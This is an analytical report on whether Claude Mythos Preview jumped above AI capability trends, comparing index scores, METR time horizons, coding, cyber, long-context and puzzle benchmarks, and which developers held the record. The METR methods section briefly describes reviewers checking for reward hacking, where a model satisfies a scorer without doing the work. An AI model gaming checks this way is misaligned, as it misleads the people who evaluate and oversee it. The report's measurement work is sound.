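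Anthropic's biggest doubt about the result is the choice of benchmarks. Most of them are too easy for Mythos Preview, so few help estimate its score precisely, and a different reasonable selection could raise or lower that score. The published intervals are probably also too narrow. Anthropic computes them by refitting the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks, and samples that large overlap heavily. For a simple average, the spread between such samples is only half the standard error.

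The gap between the two April models changed little when Anthropic used a smaller set of benchmarks. On the 11 evaluations it used to score Opus 4.8 in May, Mythos Preview was 4.2 points above Opus 4.7, compared with about 4.5 originally.

### A jump for Anthropic or for the frontier

Anthropic's trend line includes only its own models, so *How good is Mythos?*, a sceptical analysis from May, used the company's published benchmark results to estimate Mythos Preview's score on the public ECI. The estimate was 160.4, about one month ahead of the trend for all developers, with a range from one month behind to 3.7 months ahead. Replacing one flawed programming test with a better one and adding a few missing benchmarks raised the estimate to 161.5, or two months ahead.

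Opus 4.6 had scored 155.2 on the public index in February, about two points below the trend line that Epoch AI later fitted to the records of reasoning models. At 14 points a year, going from 155.2 to between 160.4 and 161.5 should take about four and a half to five and a half months, but Anthropic did it in two. At least half of the extra progress only brought the company level with the industry's trend, which supports Todd's suggestion that Anthropic was catching up.

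Catching up explains only part of the difference between the two indices. Even measured from Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview is only about two and a half to three and a half months ahead by the public estimates, compared with five on AECI. The choice of benchmarks probably explains most of the rest.

The dates are uncertain too. The sceptical analysis points out that the trend uses general release dates for other models, but the announcement date for Mythos Preview, which the public couldn't use. This places the model too early. Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, suspected that the chart instead places it too late, because he thought Anthropic had probably evaluated Mythos Preview after a longer delay than Opus 4.7.

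### The measurements side by side

The disagreement is greatest in cybersecurity. The sceptical analysis pooled several tests and put Mythos Preview 0.75 months ahead of trend. A month later, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) put it seven months ahead.

| Measure | Result for Mythos Preview | Position relative to trend |
|---|---|---|
| AECI | 5.8 points above Anthropic's line | 5 months ahead |
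| Public ECI, estimated | 160.4 to 161.5 | 1 to 2 months ahead |
| Epoch AI's cyber index | Well above OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | 7 months ahead (90% interval 3 to 13) |
| CyberGym (reproducing known software flaws) | 83% | On trend |
| Microsoft's CTI-REALM (writing rules to detect attacks) | Unsaturated | On trend |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software faults) | 93.9%, up from 80.8% for Opus 4.6 | 10 months ahead |
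| SWE-bench Pro (a newer test of the same kind) | 77.8% | 3 months ahead |
| METR's time horizon | At least 16 hours | About 6 months ahead of a six-month doubling since Opus 4.5 |

Part of the disagreement arose because the model had two versions. Some organisations tested an early checkpoint, a copy saved before training finished, while Glasswing partners received a much stronger version in April. Epoch AI found that the early version was very close to GPT-5.5. The Microsoft result in the table comes from the early version. It also measures defence, while Anthropic's main claims were about finding flaws and exploiting them.

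The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, also got different results from different versions. In May, the sceptical analysis was right that no model had completed Cooling Tower, the harder of the institute's two simulated networks. The April version later completed it in three of ten attempts, and every other model failed all ten.

CyberGym is the best evidence that Mythos Preview was on trend, but the test was probably too easy by then. Mythos Preview scored 83% and GPT-5.5 scored 82%. Epoch AI estimated that about 5% of the problems had descriptions too vague to solve as intended, and it suspected that the highest achievable score was below even 95%. Anthropic considered the test saturated and dropped it in July. Anthropic also raised Opus 4.6's reported score from 67% to 74%, which cut Mythos Preview's apparent gain over that model from 16 points to nine.

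Epoch AI's index combines about fifteen tests, including harder ones that came out after the announcement. The harder tests help separate strong models, but they could exaggerate the jump if they suit Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead on the same index, with a 90% interval of one to five months, which overlaps with the interval for Mythos Preview. The lower end of the Mythos Preview interval is three months, so some lead seems fairly secure.

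The lead was mainly in exploit development, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack. Its measured size depends on the scoring method. On ExploitBench, one of the new tests, models earn up to 16 flags for progress towards running their own code inside a browser's JavaScript engine. Claude Mythos 5, the June successor, averaged 10.8 flags when the test software prompted it to keep trying, compared with 5.6 for Opus 4.8. It produced 132 complete exploits, while Opus 4.8 produced two. The difference is 66-fold in complete exploits and about twofold in flags, which is still a large improvement.

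It is harder to tell how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws. Serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 notable organisations were 142% above their 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so the organisations could search much more code than before. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found only one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's maintainers had already used other AI scanners.

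### Two programming measures

SWE-bench Verified gives the largest lead in the table but some of the weakest evidence. The best score had hardly moved for almost a year, and the months-ahead formula divides by the past rate of progress, so any large gain after such a plateau appears to be many months ahead of trend.

Scores may have plateaued because they had reached the highest level a model could fairly achieve. OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems in February and found that about 82 were flawed. Some require a particular function name that the problem never mentions. If all 82 are impossible to solve fairly, the highest fair score is about 83.6%. Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, so it failed only 30 or 31 problems and must have passed at least 51 of the flawed ones.

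Claude Mythos Preview could have guessed some of the hidden requirements, or it could have seen the solutions in its training data. Anthropic argued that memorisation was not the main reason for the improvement. But its own estimates of memorisation were higher for SWE-bench Pro than for SWE-bench Verified, even though SWE-bench Pro uses code chosen to be less likely to appear in training data. Either SWE-bench Pro had also leaked into the training data or the estimates are unreliable.

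METR's measurement is limited instead by a shortage of long tasks. According to Tokenfeed, METR tested an early version of the model in March and estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of its 228 tasks were long enough to measure a model at this level. METR's intervals were already wide, and for Opus 4.5 METR (2026) gave one from under two hours to over 20.

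If the time horizon doubles every six months, going from Opus 4.5's 4.8 hours to Mythos Preview's 16 should take 10.4 months. It took 4.4, which puts Mythos Preview six months ahead of the trend. But Opus 4.6 was already 5.4 months ahead in February, so Mythos Preview added only about half a month. On AECI, by contrast, Opus 4.6 was close to its trend line, and nearly all of the jump came with Mythos Preview. On both measures, Anthropic's models were well above their old trends by April.

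### Possible causes

Greater model size is a plausible cause. Data Science Dojo describes Mythos as a new tier above Opus, and the public version released in June, Claude Fable 5, costs twice as much per token as Opus 4.8. Price is only indirect evidence of size, but a larger model would explain why Mythos Preview was above the line while Opus 4.7, released at nearly the same time, was on it. Mowshowitz drew the same conclusion from Opus 4.7's position.

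Claude Opus 5 complicates this explanation. In July it scored 162.1 on AECI, about the same as Mythos 5 at 161.3, and became the first Opus model above the old trend. If it is a smaller model, reaching that level by July did not require a larger one. Anthropic may have found ways to transfer the larger model's abilities to the Opus tier, or the original jump may have depended partly on methods that also worked in smaller models.

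Another possibility is that Anthropic, deliberately or not, improved the model most on the kinds of tasks in its internal tests. This would fit the smaller lead on the public index. It can't explain the whole jump, since Mythos Preview also did very well on outside groups' tests of exploit development.

Anthropic attributes the advances to research by its staff. It says it interviewed the people responsible, who reported making the advances without significant help from the AI models of the time. Anthropic calls this its most direct evidence but also the evidence it is least able to support publicly, because the details are commercially sensitive, though it gave outside reviewers more information. The explanation is compatible with a larger model, since training one successfully may require new methods.

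The remaining explanation is that AI had begun to speed up Anthropic's research. In an informal survey, staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive (geometric mean) as they would be without AI. That speedup can't explain the jump, because the model couldn't have helped much with work done before it existed, but it should affect later models.

The survey also measures staff productivity, which doesn't translate directly into faster progress because researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it observed, or about 40-fold. Suppose progress is proportional to productivity raised to some power $\varepsilon$. Anthropic's estimate implies

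$$40^{\varepsilon} = 2, \qquad \varepsilon \approx 0.19, \qquad 4^{0.19} \approx 1.3$$

A fourfold productivity gain would then speed up progress by about 30%. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated 75% instead. His estimate implies an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.4, at which a productivity gain of less than sixfold would double the speed of progress. The two estimates differ in how much they assume computing power limits research, and the survey can't show which is right. METR later said it suspected that the staff's answers were too high.

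Anthropic also followed up early reports that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions on its own. In each case the contribution was real, but smaller than people first thought or different in kind. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out an approach a person had specified. Anthropic checked only reported contributions, so it would have missed any that nobody had noticed.

### What came next

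The models that followed Mythos Preview provide a better test of acceleration than Mythos Preview does. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards, reports a score of 161.3 for Mythos 5 and 158.9 for Mythos Preview. The gain of 2.4 points in nine weeks equals 13.8 points a year, almost exactly the old rate. Anthropic concluded that the old trend line had simply moved up. METR, which tested Mythos 5 before its release, also found the results consistent with a "roughly on-trend" advance.

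AECI scores, like ECI scores, shift with each refit, so it is safest to compare models within the same fit. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, lists Mythos 5 at 159.5, down from its earlier score, and Mythos 5.1 at 162.0. The gain of 2.5 points in twelve weeks is equivalent to about 11 points a year.

The two gains add up to 4.9 points between April and September, or about 12 points a year. At the slopes measured in April, the gain would have been 11.6 points (at 28.8 points a year) or 27 points (at 67.4 points a year). The scores are too imprecise to show whether progress was slightly faster or slower than 13.6 points a year, but they rule out 67.4 and make 28.8 unlikely. Anthropic judged in September that Mythos Preview had been a one-time upward shift. The evidence up to then supports that judgment, though it covers only five months and leaves out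 any models Anthropic kept internal.

Fable 5 also helps with the problem of dates, because it went on general release on 9 June. It was still about five months ahead of Anthropic's earlier trend, so the lead on AECI didn't come only from announcing Mythos Preview early. On the public ECI, however, Fable 5 was only half a point above the trend for all developers, so Anthropic's jump relative to its own trend barely moved the public frontier off its usual path.

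Any lead Mythos Preview had over other developers' models in general capability was very brief. GPT-5.5 Pro scored about 162 on the public index in April, slightly above both estimates for Mythos Preview. The ordinary GPT-5.5 cost a quarter to a fifth as much per token as Mythos Preview and came close to it on several cyber tests. On one of the UK institute's simulated networks, GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in three.

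The lead in exploit development lasted longer. Epoch AI still rated Mythos Preview much better than GPT-5.5 in June, and Fable 5 didn't give the public access to the same skills, because its safeguards pass cybersecurity requests to an Opus model. Opus 5 matched Mythos 5 in general capability but was worse at writing exploits. On an internal Anthropic test using about 830 entry points into open-source software, both models made some progress on roughly 80% of targets, but Mythos 5 completed 13 full exploits and Opus 5 completed four.

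## Coding, agent, multimodal and long-context tests compared

Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5 were level on Anthropic's general index, but Mythos 5 wrote about three times as many complete exploits. If gains usually arrive in all domains together, such gaps are exceptions and one index is enough to date jumps in the frontier. Otherwise, the size and date of a jump depend on which domains the index covers.

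### How METR calculates a time horizon

The best-known measure for programming and for agents (models that work through many steps with tools) is the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures it. To set the length of most tasks, METR pays skilled people to attempt them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people succeed in one, two and eight hours, the task counts as 2.5 hours long. An ordinary average would be 3.7 hours because the slowest time would raise it more. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses experts' estimates or times from its quality checks.

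METR then gives the model six attempts at each task, with limits on time and tokens. Reviewers look for reward hacking, where a model satisfies the scoring program without properly doing the work. Finally, METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results, which one can write as

$$p(t) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)\big)$$

Here $p(t)$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$, $\beta$ is how steeply success falls with each doubling of task length, and $h$ is the 50% time horizon. The 80% time horizon is the task length at which $p(t)$ is 80%, which is $h / 2^{\ln 4/\beta}$. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours and a $\beta$ of 0.6 should succeed at 65% of one-hour tasks and 35% of four-hour tasks, and its 80% time horizon is 24 minutes.

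The hours describe how hard the tasks are for people, and models usually finish them several times faster. A model with a 50% chance of success at a given task length may still always succeed at some tasks and always fail at others. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

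The people whose completion times METR measures are also new to each task. METR compares them to new hires or freelancers and says professionals who already know a project would probably be faster. A two-hour time horizon therefore probably represents less than two hours of work for an employee who already knows the project.

### How fast the time horizon has doubled

METR first estimated in March 2025 that models' time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* expanded the task set from 170 to 228 and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. The estimated doubling time depends on both the starting date and the tasks.

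| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7-fold |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The first row for the new tasks still uses old estimates for the three earliest models. In the other rows, progress looks faster on the new tasks even though the models are the same. The trend line is steeper because the estimates for two versions of the older GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for the newer GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

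Both versions show faster growth in recent years, but growth can speed up without a jump. Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025) put the doubling time of the time horizon at about 135 days for 2025, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically. He had thought that much more reinforcement learning might produce a time horizon of eight hours by then. Instead, progress was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, with no very large jumps.

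Errors in the human timings affect the time horizons much more than the doubling times. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated METR's analysis with uncertainty in the timings included. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move every time horizon by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the time horizons by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

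If every task really takes people twice as long as METR thinks, every time horizon doubles, and the line on a logarithmic chart moves up without getting steeper. An error that grows with task length is more serious because it changes the slope. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given its harder tasks to stronger people. If it had, a task recorded as 16 hours might take an ordinary expert 32, even if the timings for one-hour tasks were accurate. The recorded rise from one hour to 16 would then be five doublings instead of four, and a measured doubling time of four months would really be 3.2 months.

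Doubling a model's time horizon may also be easier at some task lengths than at others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 models using a flexible curve that relates the time a task takes humans to its difficulty for AI. Difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes, so going from three minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A slight improvement in a model within this range can therefore look like a large jump.

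The frontier crossed much of that stretch in 2024, which may have inflated the growth measured from that year. Using only models above the stretch gives a check. On METR's new tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of 60 minutes in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5 had one of 320 minutes that November. This implies a doubling time of 113 days, longer than the 89 days in the table but much shorter than the long-run 196 days. The flat stretch may explain part of the recent acceleration, but probably not most of it.

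### Running out of long tasks

A time horizon is hard to measure once a model can do nearly all the tasks in the collection. The task length at which it succeeds half the time then falls among or beyond the longest tasks, and the estimate depends on a handful of results. Only 31 of METR's 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those. METR warns on its website that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

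The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes, a range of 2.1 doublings, or six months of progress at 89 days per doubling. The interval for Opus 4.6 is 3.6 doublings wide, or nearly 11 months. Cotra explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that strong models are hard to tell apart because there are few very long tasks, and the human times for those tasks are more often guesses.

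METR responded with longer tasks. Its update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), was published on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. That is about 110 days, almost the same as the 2025 rate calculated above.

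A rough check gives a similar answer. Going from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes to Astra's 40 hours takes 2.9 doublings, and the models were released about nine months apart, so each doubling took a little over three months. However, the two results come from different sets of tasks, and most of the human times in the new set are estimates. If the estimators wrote 40 hours for work that people would finish in 20, Astra would gain an extra doubling. Such an error could create an apparent jump at the point where METR switched from timing people to estimating their times.

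The update also includes tasks that a computer can't score, such as designing evaluations for METR's own researchers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff judged none of the models' designs useful, and that models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Faisal reports that the designs have improved, from "clearly below the bar" for every model a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for Claude Opus 5.5. But these grades only rank the results, so they can't show whether judgement improved at the same rate as programming.

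### Measured tasks and everyday work

Data from real work suggest a much shorter time horizon than METR's results do. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares figures from OpenAI and Google with estimates derived from METR's results through the ECI. At an 80% success rate, the internal time horizon was about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. The derived estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

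A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or a year and a half of progress at the current rate. If the factor were constant, it would not affect whether progress came in jumps. But Naam found that OpenAI's internal time horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the METR extrapolation did. This is some of the best evidence that models have improved faster on checkable tasks than on ordinary work, but it covers only four months. Employees may also have given the models messier tasks as the models improved, which would hide some of the progress.

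METR found a similar problem in its earlier research. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and their results dropped substantially when METR judged the whole piece of work instead of relying on an automatic check. Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work, and Hong reports that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on the ECI.

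### SWE-bench Verified

*From BERT to Frontier Agents* (Kaliaperumal, 2026) tracks scores from October 2024 to July 2026 on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models try to fix 500 real software faults. The odds in the last column are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure.

| Date | Model | Score | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49.0% | 1.0 |
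| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 72.5% | 2.6 |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.8% | 3.3 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 85.1% | 5.7 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.0% | 32 |

Kaliaperumal fitted a straight line to the log-odds of 14 results and found that the odds rose 5.8-fold a year. At that rate, a steady rise from the first score would have reached 87% in November 2025 and 95% in July 2026. The record score was about ten points below this projection in November 2025 and slightly above it in July 2026.

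The data can't support much of a conclusion about this apparent plateau and subsequent jump. The scores mix developers' own results with independent ones, and different harnesses can give the same model different scores. Scores near the top of the scale are also unreliable, because OpenAI found about 82 of the 500 problems to be flawed and a few problems can change the odds of success substantially. A model that fails 15 problems has odds of about 32 to 1, while one that fails 25 has odds of 19 to 1.

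Two similar programming tests can rank models differently. In Kaliaperumal's comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.2% on SWE-bench Verified and Claude Fable 5 scored 95.0%. On the newer SWE-bench Pro, Fable 5 scored 80.0% and Sol 64.6%. Both models were so close to the maximum score on SWE-bench Verified that it had almost no room to show a gap that large. Sol also led on Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work. "Coding" is therefore too broad a domain to support a single conclusion about who leads or how far the frontier moved.

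### A network that models either break into or don't

Some cybersecurity tests record only whether a model completed the whole task. In the UK AI Security Institute's Cooling Tower network, for example, the April version of Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts, and every other model in the comparison failed all ten.

An improvement much smaller than a jump could take models from never succeeding to sometimes succeeding. If a break-in requires 20 independent steps, a model that completes each step 90% of the time would succeed in 12% of attempts and have about a 27% chance of failing ten attempts in a row. Raising its success rate per step to 94% would give it about three successes in ten. The weaker models might instead have got stuck at the first step every time, in which case the improvement was far larger.

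More attempts and the share of steps each model completed would help tell these cases apart. The final result alone shows only that one model sometimes crosses a practical threshold. For a company with a similar network, that may matter more than whether the underlying skill rose smoothly.

### Images, screens and puzzles

Multimodal models can handle images, and often sound or video, as well as text. One demanding use of vision is operating a computer, where a model must read the screen and decide where to click. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests this, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6% for Astra, compared with 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also took about 40 minutes per task, down from 75. A chart of scores would show the seven-point gain but not the time saved, which could matter just as much to someone deciding whether to use the model.

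Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzle games, have risen far more abruptly. Sol set a record of 7.8%, and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% about two weeks later. Astra then scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with a different one, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026).

Opus 5's gain on ARC-AGI-3 seems not to extend to puzzles in general. On Witness, a separate puzzle benchmark, it scored 43.4, statistically tied with Fable 5 and Moonshot's Kimi K3. Kaliaperumal suggests that Opus 5 had trained on material similar to ARC-AGI-3. A fourfold rise on one benchmark therefore may not be a jump even in the domain it tests, and a second test of the same skill is a useful way to check.

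### Long documents

A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can take in at once. Developers advertise this number, but a model may accept a million tokens and still miss most of what they contain. The usable length is the longest input on which the model still does well enough. RULER, a set of tests that Nvidia researchers released in 2024, counts a length as usable if the model's average score stays above 85.6%, the score of a small older model on inputs of 4,000 tokens. By this standard, a version of GPT-4 with an advertised window of 128,000 tokens had a usable length of 64,000.

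Usable length, the longest input at which a model still meets a pass mark, can jump even if ability doesn't. Suppose a model scores 90% at 32,000 tokens and loses one point each time the length doubles. With a pass mark of 85.6%, its usable length is 512,000 tokens. A successor that scores three points higher at every length has a usable length of about four million tokens, eight times as long. Reporting the scores at each length avoids this problem.

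In the simplest long-context tests, the model has to find one fact hidden in a long text. Models can often do this by matching words, so these tests became easy early. MRCR, a harder retrieval test from OpenAI, uses a long conversation containing several very similar requests. The model has to reproduce the answer to a particular one, such as the second poem about a given animal. Multi-step tests require the model to combine what it finds. GraphWalks, for example, fills the context window with a list of connections between points, and the model has to work out which points can be reached from a given point in a given number of steps.

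Multi-step tests magnify small losses in accuracy, just as all-or-nothing scoring does. If a model's accuracy on each passage falls from 95% to 80% in a longer text, its accuracy on questions that depend on five passages falls from about 77% to 33%.

Long-context ability doesn't always improve along with other skills. GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenAI's cheapest model of July 2026, scored 41.3% on MRCR, while GPT-5.5, the flagship from 11 weeks earlier, scored 81.5%. Yet in Kaliaperumal's comparison, Luna matched or beat GPT-5.5 on most tests of agent and professional work, and apparently on GraphWalks, another long-context test. Two long-context tests may therefore rank the same models differently.

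Long-context results are harder to compare between companies because developers report them on different benchmarks and often at different context lengths. Long agent tasks are a poor substitute for long-context tests. For example, Moonshot tuned a setup with a million-token window for Kimi K3 on tasks such as BrowseComp, which tests whether a model can find obscure facts on the web. A high score could come from good searching or note-taking, so it doesn't show how well the model reads a million tokens at once.

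### Whether scores rise together

In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025), METR applied its time-horizon method to nine benchmarks, often using rough estimates of how long the tasks take people. Time horizons for software, mathematics and science questions were doubling every two to six months. Those for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate. Tesla's self-driving software improved more slowly, at about 0.6 doublings a year. METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

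Domains with similar growth rates can still reach the same level at different times. A gap of 40 to 100 times is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, so at one doubling every four months, computer use would reach a given time horizon about two years after software. A new method that produced a jump in both could make hour-long tasks possible in software but only minute-long tasks possible in computer use.

Another way to study joint movement is principal-component analysis. It finds the weighted combination of benchmark scores that varies most between models, then a second combination, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) found that the first component was general capability, since models that did well on one benchmark tended to do well on the others. The second separated models that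 were good at agent tasks but weaker at vision and mathematics. It was named "Claudiness" because Claude models stood out on it.

A dominant first principal component is good evidence that one number can rank models, but weak evidence that gains in different skills arrive in the same release. For example, suppose a developer starts at zero in coding and science and releases six models. The first, third and fifth each add ten points in coding and nothing in science, while the second, fourth and sixth each add ten points in science and nothing in coding. No release improves both skills, yet the correlation between the six pairs of scores is 0.85. The first principal component of the standardised scores accounts for $(1 + 0.85)/2$, or about 93%, of the variation.

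The same problem affects Amin (2026), in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, a small preprint on 34 models from ten developers. Amin compared scores on SWE-bench Verified with scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and found a correlation of 0.72. The fitted line is

$$\text{GPQA} = 0.513 \times \text{SWE-bench} + 46.4$$

Amin treats the distance from this line as a sign of each developer's emphasis. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 91.3% in science, slightly above the roughly 88% that the line predicts from its coding score of 80.8%. On average, Anthropic's models were 6.9 points below the line and Google's were 5.5 points above it. DeepSeek's moved from 11.2 points above to 4.7 below over four releases, as coding improved faster relative to science.

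The relation between coding and science scores also varied by company. Each extra point in coding went with 1.15 points in science at Google but only 0.23 at DeepSeek. Each slope is based on four to ten models, and most scores are the developers' own. Changing only the amount of computation used to answer moved GPT-5.4 by 7.8 points relative to the line, about as much as a typical model's distance from it. The preprint therefore gives reasonable evidence that developers' profiles differ, but much weaker evidence about why.

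To find out whether gains coincide, one would correlate score changes between successive releases instead of the scores themselves. In the invented example, that correlation is −1. Real changes would be noisy, particularly near the top of a benchmark. In Amin's data, the five best coding models were within 1.3 points of one another in coding but spread over 9.1 points in science.

### Four scores instead of one

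A Bayesian extension of the ECI from the summer of 2026 gives every model four abilities. Its expected score on a benchmark has roughly this form:

$$\text{expected score} = g_b + (1-g_b)\,\sigma\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{4} \lambda_{bk}\theta_{mk} - d_b\Big)$$

Here $\theta_{mk}$ is model $m$'s ability on axis $k$, $\lambda_{bk}$ is how much benchmark $b$ depends on that ability, $d_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $g_b$ is the score from guessing. The four axes that emerged correspond roughly to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agent work, and older question-answering tests. Because the formula adds the abilities, a model can make up for a weakness on one axis with strength on another.

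The four-axis version predicted held-out scores much better than a single index did. The record score on its agent axis also seemed to be rising faster with the latest releases, while records on the other axes showed no sign of slowing. This fits the idea that agent skills have recently improved faster than the rest.

It is less suitable for finding jumps, though. Only 6% of model-benchmark pairs have a score, and without extra assumptions, repeated runs produced different sets of axes. The researchers therefore assumed that each model in a family is probably better than its predecessor, by an amount that grows with the time between them. The data can override this assumption, but where scores are few, it pulls the estimates towards steady progress. On the axis for older tests, the assumption largely determines the newest models' positions, because nobody had run those models on the main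 benchmarks.

### How an average hides or exaggerates a jump

The step from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra shows how differently one pair of models can compare.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ECI, as first published | 162 | 166 |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 65.7% | 72.6% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 7.8% | 62.7% (standard harness) |

Some of the difference comes from how steeply each benchmark responds to capability. Between the two models, the odds of success rose 1.4-fold on OSWorld 2.0 and 20-fold on ARC-AGI-3. A single general gain in capability could explain both increases only if the slope of ARC-AGI-3 were about nine times that of OSWorld 2.0. The slopes of WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which Epoch AI used to illustrate how slopes vary, differ by a factor of 2.6. So if the test conditions were comparable, Astra's puzzle-solving probably improved much more than its computer use.

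Epoch AI also calculates separate indices for mathematics and software engineering. When Astra came out, Lee gave it a record 170 in mathematics but only 164 in software engineering, three points behind Claude Fable 5.1. Astra therefore raised the general frontier but not the software frontier.

A hypothetical release shows how the weights can affect the result. Suppose scores in every domain normally rise by seven points in six months. Six months after the last record, a new model scores 21 points higher in coding, seven points higher in mathematics and no higher in vision or long context.

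| Domain | Gain | Months ahead of trend | Equal weights | Coding-heavy weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 21 | 12 | 25% | 70% |
| Mathematics | 7 | 0 | 25% | 10% |
| Vision | 0 | −6 | 25% | 10% |
| Long context | 0 | −6 | 25% | 10% |
| **Average** | | | **0 months ahead** | **7.2 months ahead** |

If all domains are weighted equally, a year's jump in coding disappears from the average. If coding gets 70% of the weight, the model appears more than seven months ahead overall, although it has fallen behind in half the domains. An analyst who published only the average could report either steady progress or a major jump from the same release, depending on the weights.

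The ECI has no fixed percentages like these. A domain gains influence when it has many benchmarks, when those benchmarks have steep slopes, and when the newest models score in the middle of their range, so the weights can shift as new tests replace old ones. Publishing the domain indices next to the general one, as Epoch AI did for Astra, makes such a shift much easier to notice.

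## Comparing developers: lags, lead changes and concentration

Domain indices can differ on which developer is ahead and on how far the frontier moved. The comparisons below mostly use the general ECI because it covers the most developers over the longest period.

### Shares of the record

The ECI data that Epoch AI used on 1 September 2026 contain eighteen records, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Only three developers set them. The table shows each developer's share of the records, the 1,267 days in first place, and the 36.3-point rise in the record after GPT-4.

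| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records set | 13 (72%) | 3 (17%) | 2 (11%) | 1.8 |
| Days in first place | 1,020 (81%) | 208 (16%) | 39 (3%) | 1.5 |
| Points added to the record | 29.3 (81%) | 2.3 (6%) | 4.7 (13%) | 1.5 |

The last column turns the shares $s_i$ into a single number:

$$\text{effective number} = \frac{1}{\sum_i s_i^2}$$

The effective number is 3 if three developers have a third each, and 1 if one developer has everything. For the first row it is $1/(0.72^2 + 0.17^2 + 0.11^2) \approx 1.8$. Economists use the same sum of squares to measure how concentrated a market is.

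On every measure in the table, the record was more concentrated than if two developers had shared it equally. Second place depends on the measure. Anthropic led for five times as long as Google, but Google's two records added twice as many points as Anthropic's three. Adding GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 to the list raises the effective number of record-setters only from 1.78 to 1.85.

GPT-4 led for a year, and no later model has come close. Epoch AI calculated in July 2026 that the models after it led for a median of about seven weeks. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* presents this as a sign of much fiercer competition, with 17 changes of lead since GPT-4. But in the September data, eight of those 17 changes were from one OpenAI model to another. If we count consecutive OpenAI models as a single spell, OpenAI usually led for about six months at a time. Its four spells after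 GPT-4 lasted 72, 200, 216 and 180 days, while its rivals' completed spells lasted 40, 84, 16 and 23 days.

These counts include every new record, however small the increase. Claude 3 Opus took the record from GPT-4 by 0.3 points, although the 90% interval around each score was more than six points wide. If a record had to beat the last one by two points, only ten of the eighteen would count, nine from OpenAI and one from Google. Anthropic would have none before September 2026. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would miss the threshold by 0.04 points, which shows how arbitrary such a threshold is.

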